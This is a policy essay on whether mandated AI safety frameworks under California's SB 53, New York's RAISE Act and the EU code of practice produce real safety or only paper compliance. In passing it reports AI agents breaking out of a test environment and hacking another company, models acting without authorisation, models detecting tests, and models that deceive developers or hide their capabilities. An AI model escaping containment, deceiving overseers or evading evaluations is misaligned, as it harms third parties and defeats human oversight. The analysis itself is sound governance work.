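# Whether legally required safety frameworks make AI labs safer or only compliant

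## What the laws ask of AI labs, and what compliance-driven safety means

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their models carry some catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm too large or irreversible for society to learn from the first accident. The usual examples are a biological weapon built with a model's help and an autonomous system that its developer can no longer control. Since 2025 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted rules that require the largest developers to write a safety framework, a document that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks from their models. In most cases, developers must also publish the framework and follow it.

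It is unclear what such a duty achieves. A company that has to describe its precautions may find that it needs to acquire some. That would increase its safety capacity, meaning the people, skills, tools and authority it uses to find and reduce danger. Or the company may produce the document and little else. Compliance-driven safety is safety work that aims to satisfy a legal requirement and goes no further, and it can look respectable from outside. AI labs have only about a year of experience with this question, while accountants, reactor operators, airlines and oil companies have decades.

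### From voluntary promises to legal duties

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and companies began publishing them that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

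In most frameworks, the company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises stronger protections if the tests find it. Microsoft, for instance, rates a model as high risk if it gives meaningful help to a person with a science or engineering education who wants to build and deliver a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The protections include securing the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) against theft and limiting what users can get out of the model. Eight of the twelve frameworks also set conditions for halting development.

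These documents promised little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, and one of the researchers had helped to design it. It also measures what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. Another result is harder to dismiss. A company that copied the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so labs were leaving out commitments that their competitors had already made.

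Companies also did not reliably keep voluntary promises. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research on earlier commitments that found companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights.

Legislators have since given safety frameworks legal force. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which commits them to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois were still considering bills when *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the field, but both have since adopted laws. The report, written at the request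 of California's governor, sums up its case for more transparency as "trust but verify". Ignoring its own framework risked embarrassment for a lab in 2024, but may now break the law in California, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation.

### Regulating how a company plans

Laws that require safety frameworks are a form of management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classified regulation by the stage of a firm's activity at which the government steps in. A technical rule applies when the firm acts and prescribes a device or method. For an AI lab, that might be a particular filter on the model's answers. A performance rule applies to results and limits the harm the firm may cause, for example by setting a maximum success rate on a test of weapons advice. A management-based rule applies earlier,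 at the planning stage, and requires the firm to plan and manage its own risks without prescribing the technical measures. Under such a rule, an AI lab would have to work out which dangers its models pose and what it will do about them.

Liability makes a firm pay for harm after it happens. That gives firms a reason to be careful, but Coglianese and Lazer point out that it is sometimes too weak by itself. Liability seems poorly suited to catastrophic risk because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

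American food safety rules use this method. Since 1996 meat and poultry plants have had to list the hazards at every step of processing, find the points where they can control each one, set a limit for each point, and decide in advance what to do when a reading exceeds the limit. Government inspectors can read the plan, check the records and take samples, though they do not approve the plan beforehand. But Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that inspectors typically lacked the microbiology expertise to judge the plans.

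Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation makes most sense when firms differ a lot or change quickly, so that no single technical rule fits, and when the government cannot easily measure the harm, so that performance rules fail. Frontier AI meets both conditions. The technology changes within months, and measurement is getting harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second full *International AI Safety Report* that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed before release. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, accordingly recommend management-based regulation for AI. They compare it to a dog's leash, which allows movement but protects bystanders only while someone holds it firmly.

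How much the government must enforce depends on what the firm would do without a law. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, planning costs the firm an amount C. Carrying out the plan then brings a payoff M, which can be negative. Beforehand, the firm can only estimate its expected value, E(M). If E(M) is greater than C and M turns out positive, the firm will plan and act without any law. If planning looks unprofitable but M would turn out positive, the government only has to enforce the planning, because the firm will then carry out the plan in its own interest. If planning looks unprofitable and M is negative, the government has to enforce both. Coglianese and Lazer think this last case is probably the most common. Catastrophic AI risk very likely belongs there, because a lab bears the full cost of holding back a model but would suffer only part of the harm this prevents.

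### How a duty to document could build safety capacity

A planning duty most directly affects which problems a company looks for. Searching costs money, so managers don't look for some problems even where a solution would pay for itself. The duty makes them fund the search, and they may then find that acting on the evidence is in their interest. AI labs could search for far more than they do now. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The companies' frameworks concentrate on a fixed list of dangers, such as weapons and cyberattacks.

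A duty can also settle who is responsible, by making a company state who decides and who checks the decision. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Governance also had the widest gap between the best promises in the industry (75%) and the median (20%). One explanation Stelling and colleagues offer is that labs can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still immature. If so, governance is probably what a law can change fastest. It is also the easiest thing to fake, since drawing up an organisation chart takes little effort.

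Legally required frameworks also give employees more leverage inside the company to argue for safety. An employee might think a model needs another month of testing when a competitor is about to launch. Under a voluntary framework, that employee can appeal to principle and the company's reputation. If the framework is legally required, they can also argue that launching early would break a published commitment and expose the company to a fine, and the company's lawyers may well agree.

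Publication also makes it harder for companies to weaken their commitments unnoticed. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened theirs between versions of a framework without a clear justification. Without a log of changes, outsiders have trouble telling a sensible revision from a retreat. A regulator with both versions can demand an explanation.

### How the same duty could displace it

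Problems start because the company writes the rule that it must then obey. Coglianese and Lazer illustrate this with numbers. If a firm sees a 10% chance that an investigation will uncover a saving of $1 million, the investigation is worth up to $100,000 to the firm. If there is also a 10% chance that it will uncover a problem the regulator will make the firm fix for $2 million, the expected value drops to minus $100,000, and the firm does better not to look. If it does look, it has a reason to hide what it finds. They therefore think that a law requiring firms to carry out their plans must also require them to make plans, and to do so openly.

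A lab that has to write a safety framework can still write a vague one. If it commits to a measurable threshold, a prosecutor can test whether it complied. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to significant actions, including pauses in development, and xAI introduced its framework as an outline of procedures that it "may utilize". Much of this wording predates California's penalties, but the penalties give labs more reason to use it.

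Once a document can cost the company money in court, lawyers will also review it and perhaps draft it, and their task is to limit what the company owes. The engineers who know which tests are weak then have less say over the text. They may also have less time for testing, because the few people who can judge whether a model would help with a pathogen must also write up that judgement for the regulator. How much testing time is lost depends on whether the lab hires more of these experts or gives the ones it has more work.

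That leaves attention to the letter of the rule, which the sums of money involved encourage. In the two-step model, a firm with a plan carries it out only if M is greater than minus P, where P is the penalty it expects for failing to do so. If a delayed release would cost a lab $50 million, an invented but modest figure, an expected penalty of $1 million will not change the decision unless reputation, customers and the regulator's other powers make up the difference. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reviews work by Schuett, an AI governance researcher, who similarly argued that the high cost of a pause gives developers strong incentives for superficial compliance.

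### Decoupling and symbolic compliance

Sociologists have studied superficial compliance for half a century. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why so many organisations have formal structures that bear little relation to their daily work. They argued that organisations need legitimacy as well as results, so they adopt the offices, plans and procedures that society regards as proper. Because these would often interfere with the work, organisations keep the two separate. Meyer and Rowan called this gap between formal policies and what staff do "decoupling". In their example, hospitals treat patients but pay little attention to cure rates. When organisations decouple, inspection becomes ceremonial, goals become vague, and performance data become hard to see.

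Decoupling can happen even when staff act in good faith. They may work out among themselves what the official procedures cannot handle, and a lab's researchers may do careful safety work that no framework mentions. But Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling above all where outsiders cannot easily judge the output, and they named research and development units as one example. This is awkward for the new laws, because the main argument for regulating a lab's planning is that its results are hard to measure, and plans most easily diverge from the work when results are hard to measure.

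The sociologist Lauren Edelman showed in 1992 how law can encourage symbolic compliance, in which a firm creates visible structures that signal obedience, whether or not they change its conduct. The US Civil Rights Act banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to decide for themselves what compliance meant. According to the summary of her argument in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), this happens when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures and is weakly enforced. Employers created new offices and positions, and responses that survived legal challenge spread to other firms. In a later book, Edelman added that companies' understanding of the law tends to shape the legal system in turn. For example, a court may accept a complaints procedure as proof of reasonable effort without asking whether it reduced discrimination.

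Laws on safety frameworks are designed to regulate procedure, their key terms are still unclear, and their enforcement has only recently begun. The loop that Edelman described began early here, because legislators drew on frameworks that the labs had already written. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, observed that American law in areas from the environment to health care reduces liability for firms with "effective" compliance structures, and found little evidence that such structures deter misconduct. Labs do share the public's interest in avoiding a catastrophe, since a lab might not survive one it caused, whereas an employer may live with discrimination for decades. But meat plants also have an interest in not poisoning their customers, and Coglianese and Lazer still found their incentives too weak, because few people can trace an infection back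 to one plant.

### Signs that separate the two outcomes

In theory, a legal duty could make an organisation safer or only compliant, so the evidence has to come from what organisations do once the duty applies. Outsiders can at least partly observe five signs of which outcome occurred, and they apply to reactor operators and airlines as well as AI labs.

- Specific promises. An outsider should be able to tell whether the company kept its word. All twelve labs scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable". This sign is the easiest to check and says the least about conduct, and a precise promise can still be a trivial one.
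- Staff and budget. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that a regulator can learn a good deal from whether a firm has hired people with the right training and studied the causes of its hazards. Edelman's employers also created positions, however, so it matters whether the new people do technical work and whether they can stop anything.
- Problems that the organisation finds before outsiders do. A company with real capacity should usually learn of its failures ahead of journalists, customers or independent researchers, and should change its procedures afterwards. Raw counts mislead here, since a better search turns up more problems.
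- Delayed releases. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment. A product that waited because of a test result is much better evidence than the clause, provided that the delay had no ordinary commercial cause.
- Changed decisions. The strongest sign is a choice that went differently because of what the safety work found, against the company's short-term interest.

Labs have strengthened safeguards without a law requiring it, which makes the laws' effect harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. California's law had not yet taken effect. A legal duty deserves credit only for what labs do beyond these voluntary steps.

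## California's SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it

California was the first American state to enact a law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety precautions, and to be truthful about them. It does not limit how dangerous a model may be or prescribe any test or safeguard. Its first year gives some early evidence on whether a legal duty changes what companies do when they had already promised to do much of what it requires.

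### What the statute requires

Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers". The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 53*) defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller companies above the computing threshold have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

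The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

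A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. Some were already standard in voluntary frameworks, such as the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, and the protection of model weights. Voluntary frameworks had been weak on others. The framework must cover the governance practices that make the company follow it, an area where Stelling and colleagues scored most labs low. It must also cover the use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards, and the company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The remaining subjects are technical standards, the review of risk assessments before a model goes into use, responses to incidents, and updates to the framework.

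However, developers only have to describe what they do about each of these. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written in the last days before the bill passed, calls this a "very light-touch approach" that requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. A lab that asks outsiders to run one test a year could apparently satisfy the item on outside assessment by saying so.

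A large developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps the company took to follow its framework. A system card, which labs already publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards, can serve as this report. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

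Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority such as the police within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The term covers four kinds of event:

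- someone steals or tampers with model weights and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is hurt;
- a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework and prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. Either violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue. A company accused of a misleading statement can defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but the text contains no such defence for a company that breaks its framework. For the smallest company that counts as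 a large developer, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Companies may change their frameworks, which they must review at least once a year. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. As written, the law seems to allow a lab to weaken a rule and release a model under the weaker rule before publishing the change or its justification. The transparency report, which is due by the release, might reveal the change sooner.

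### What legislators took out

SB 53 is a much weaker successor to SB 1047, a bill that its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, got through the legislature in 2024 but Newsom vetoed. According to the Assembly committee, SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, including the ability to shut it down completely. It would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors, with a new state board setting the auditing standards. If a model caused harm or an imminent threat, penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and 30% for repeat offences. For example, the first penalty for a model trained with $200 million of computing power could have been as much as $20 million.

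Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He then commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, which SB 53 draws on.

Legislators also scaled back SB 53 before passing it. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a draft that required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the audit requirement, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower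 protections. The draft also required developers to publish their assessments of risk from internal use, whereas the final law requires them to send confidential summaries.

Removing the audits probably weakened the law as a check on conduct more than any other change. An auditor looks directly for decoupling by comparing what a company does with what it wrote in its safety framework. Without auditors, the state depends on what companies report, what employees disclose and what outsiders happen to notice.

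Much the same happened in New York. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. According to her office's announcement, the amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline. Unlike California, New York will also have an office inside its Department of Financial Services that assesses large developers and publishes yearly reports.

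An office like New York's could matter more than the size of the fine, because it raises the chance that somebody notices a violation. California divides the work among an emergency agency that receives reports, a technology department that advises on definitions, and an attorney general who can sue. None of them exists mainly to read frameworks closely and check them against what the labs do. New York's office will still need people who can judge a biological or cyber risk assessment. American meat inspectors lacked comparable expertise.

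Illinois has also followed California with SB 315. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi, 2026), describes the frameworks in both states as inspired by SB 53.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. In a letter that the Assembly committee reproduces, the company wrote that the bill would formalise practices it and other leading labs already followed. By that account, the law would add little new safety work but would be useful for keeping existing work going. Anthropic argued that labs with increasingly powerful models could otherwise face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. If the law requires every large lab to maintain these programmes, no lab can gain an advantage by cutting them first.

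Anthropic said SB 53 would create "a level playing field". That is a reasonable argument about competition, but it is weaker when each company writes its own rules. The law does nothing directly to close the wide gap that Stelling and colleagues found between the best and worst voluntary frameworks, and a lab with a more detailed framework takes on more liability. The law makes it harder for a company to abandon its promises quietly, but the company can still abandon them if it publishes a justification.

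Ziosi, by contrast, argues that early rules may entrench the wrong practices because AI changes so fast, but that waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. Companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it, and government bodies verify their claims. Other governments would then learn what works from California's choices in carrying out the law, such as how much detail to expect in a framework.

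Anyone can already read the frameworks and transparency reports, but the law provides much less for verification. It gives no agency the power to inspect a lab, and it exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from California's public records law. The public will get anonymised, aggregated accounts of the incidents and whistleblower reports, the first of which are not due until January 2027. With so few companies in scope, these may not reveal much. Ziosi accepts that SB 53 is only a first step and that California must strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. Some contributors to the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI, or the state office that receives the incident reports. They know the subject well but are also close to the people the law regulates.

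The harshest assessment is Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, which rates SB 53 against ten principles on a four-level scale. It rates the law "partial" on three principles (security, transparency and cooperation), "vague" on five, including safety and accountability, and "absent" on two. The reasons include that the law provides no power to prohibit a release, no independent audits and no dedicated regulator. It concludes that catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, whereas SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

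Some of the low marks have little to do with catastrophic risk. One of the "absent" ratings, for instance, concerns where training data came from and who owns it. The phrase about intentions is also slightly unfair, since companies must publish the results of their risk assessments and can be fined for breaking their commitments. The criticism of accountability is harder to answer, because an outsider usually cannot tell from a summary of results whether the tests were good enough to support the company's conclusion.

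The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations had the opposite worry, that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to fix violations and wanted the state to concentrate on material failures. Both sets of critics may have a point, because it is much easier to prove that a document is missing than that it is poor. If the state mostly pursues violations that are easy to prove, companies will learn to keep their paperwork complete, and the quality of the testing behind it will matter less.

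### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to rate its models' risks before release. But OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this threshold, and was treating it as high because it could not rule that out.

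Under the framework, OpenAI may not release a high-risk model before putting safeguards in place, as Fortune (2026) reported at the launch. To guard against people misusing the model, OpenAI used safety training and automated monitoring, and reserved advanced capabilities for trusted users. The dispute concerned safeguards against the model itself. The framework called for protections in case a model with high cyber capability behaved deceptively, sabotaged safety research or hid what it could do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these protections, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

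OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. It said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but it believed, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

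The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked the autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

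OpenAI treated uncertainty differently in the two halves of the rule. It applied the stricter rating for cybersecurity because it could not rule out the danger. It also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but there it chose the interpretation that required less of it. Its indirect tests may have justified this choice, but outsiders could not check.

The episode also exposes a gap in SB 53. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but the law has no equivalent rule for frameworks. A company that writes its framework loosely can later choose the meaning that suits it, and a prosecutor then has to prove that meaning wrong. OpenAI might also have owed the public a revised framework and a justification if the system card changed what the framework required, but not if the card merely explained the existing text. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project,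 called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can adopt almost any plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026 it had announced no action on the complaint. The same safeguard had come up again in July, after OpenAI's models acted without authorisation and Fortune (2026) reported that experts were questioning whether the company had stayed within its own limits.

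### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, over a different matter. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. By the end of September, Bonta's office had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI, as it announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

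The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies and of misleading the public about how closely it contained and monitored its experimental models. These allegations resemble what SB 53 prohibits, but the complaint's front page cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, and not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice, so SB 53 may still play a part in the case.

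The orders a judge can issue under the older laws are probably part of their appeal. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 1047 would have let him seek court orders under a law written for AI.

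OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. It told Boone that since July it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is accurate, a year of mandatory disclosure had not given the attorney general what he needed to judge how OpenAI contained its models.

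### The OpenAI dismissals and the limits of whistleblower protection

The state might also learn from employees that a lab is not following its framework. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's October report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

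The three researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside testing organisation. He said that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Outsiders can't tell whose account is more accurate without seeing the communications.

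SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may well include safety researchers at a frontier lab. They are protected when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can temporarily block retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter colleagues from speaking up. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and inform their directors at least quarterly.

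SB 53 protects employees only when they disclose a concern to certain recipients: the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists, the public or outside evaluators such as METR. If one of the three had taken a concern about catastrophic risk to a manager, SB 53 could protect that conversation, but it would not protect a message to METR saying the same thing. An employee who thinks an outside evaluator is getting an incomplete picture is therefore protected under SB 53 when telling the attorney general, but not when telling the evaluator, even though the law requires a lab to describe in its framework how it uses outside parties to assess its risks. These clauses also don't protect people who work at an evaluator or a lab's contractors.

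## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union gives AI companies much more detailed instructions than California does, but most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. The AI Act, which is binding, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that stems from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The company must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

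The Act doesn't specify how to do this, and the code of practice supplies a method. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting and published the final text in July 2025. The Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk, and two shorter chapters cover transparency and copyright. A company can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, but following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the code's stated objectives in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

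Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still meet all its duties under the Act and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that non-signatories such as Meta compare their own measures with the code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code as a minimum standard of practice that may also shape expectations outside Europe.

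The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

### From the framework to the model report

A signatory first writes a safety framework. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the framework to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the company's model has not reached. The framework must also justify how the company will use the tiers to decide what level of risk is acceptable, outline the safeguards for each tier, and estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. The company must send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within five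 business days of confirming the framework.

The company must check whether its framework is still adequate and whether staff followed it at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or near miss that casts doubt on the framework. It must record each departure and the reason for it, and every new version needs a changelog that explains what changed and why. Because the company is checking itself, this is a poor substitute for the outside audits that California's legislators removed from SB 53, but it does require someone in the company to look for decoupling between the framework and practice and to record what they find.

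Every signatory must next identify the risks. It must consider four in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also search for others, drawing on past incidents and warnings from the AI Office. For each risk, it must write scenarios for how the risk could lead to harm.

The company then analyses each risk. It gathers evidence from outside the model, such as incident databases and expert interviews, and tests what the model can do and tends to do. The tests must include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour. The company uses this evidence and the test results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, either as a number or as a label such as "moderate".

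The lab must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its assessment. Suppose a lab has defined the risk as unacceptable once a model can substantially help a novice make a known pathogen, and its tests put a new model just short of that. The tests may have missed some of what the model can do, so the lab should probably treat the model as over the limit. If the risk is unacceptable, the lab may not continue to develop, release or use the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

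SB 53 contains no such rule. A safety margin would also have been relevant to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, since OpenAI had no definitive test of the model's autonomy. Still, the lab chooses the tiers and the margin and makes the decision.

The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The code's examples include filtering training data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, and giving access to vetted users first. The company must also state which attackers, including insiders, its security is meant to stop. A model is exempt from the security measures if anyone can already download the weights of a more capable one.

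Before releasing a model, the company must send the AI Office a model report that includes a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and how the company decided to go ahead. This comes close to a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A system card can just list tests and scores, but a model report must connect the results to a conclusion that a competent reader can challenge.

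Few people will see the full frameworks and model reports, because signatories only have to publish summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California's approach is nearly the reverse, since companies publish their documents and give the state little beyond them. The European arrangement is better suited to sensitive details about weapons or security, but it depends heavily on how well the AI Office reviews what it receives.

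### Outside evaluators and incident reports

The code gives outside evaluators a larger role than SB 53 does, which only requires a company to describe how it uses them. Before releasing a model, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company searched for evaluators and found none suitable. A company that doesn't want outside testing could abuse the second exception. The AI Office has held a workshop on what makes an evaluator qualified and independent, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

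After release, signatories must normally give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who act responsibly, and they may not delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. SB 53 has no comparable protection for evaluators.

Deadlines for reporting a serious incident range from two days, when a model disrupts critical infrastructure, to 15 days for some other serious harms. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. Companies investigate their own incidents, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* criticises the EU rules for not requiring an independent outside investigation.

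### Whether a regulator can verify a healthy risk culture

The code also covers how a company organises its safety work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Roughly, this means that someone supervises the whole, managers answer for particular risks, someone helps and monitors those managers, and someone checks that the arrangement works. Signatories must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the job.

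Under Measure 8.3, signatories also promise to promote "a healthy risk culture" and to ensure that the people responsible take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to risk. The code gives examples of what would indicate such a culture: leaders explain the framework to staff, employees can challenge decisions, staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company does not retaliate against anyone who takes a concern to the authorities.

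A regulator can verify parts of this by reading the whistleblowing policy, asking for the survey results and counting the reports that staff made. It is much harder to learn whether people answered the survey honestly, or whether staff made few reports because there were few problems or because they were afraid. A company can also run the survey mainly because the code mentions one, and Meyer and Rowan would expect such a survey to be decoupled from how the company actually works. The Commission's report contains a detailed checklist for dividing up responsibilities but none for culture. That may be wise, because a checklist for culture would mostly test whether the company has the right documents.

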